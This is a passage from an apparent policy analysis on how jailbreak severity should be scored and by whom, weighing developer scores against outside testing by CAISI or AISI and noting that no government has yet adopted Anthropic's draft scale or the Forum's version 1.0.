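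Testing on other companies' models is the strongest part of this proposal, because it would let someone other than the developer measure capability gain. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls in June, and a department that has just ordered a model offline has a reason to find the jailbreak serious. Foreign governments and companies might trust an assessment more if CAISI conducted it jointly with AISI.

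The organisation that maintains the scale doesn't have to be the one that applies it. The developer could give a provisional score on the first day, so that work on a fix can begin, and an outside tester could repeat the capability comparison within a week or two. The independent organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for publishing repair times could publish both scores. A large difference would be informative, provided the tester named the tasks and models it used and kept the jailbreak secret.

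No scale has reached that stage. Anthropic has launched its draft alongside a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, and other companies and testers still use their own criteria. No government appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale or the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.
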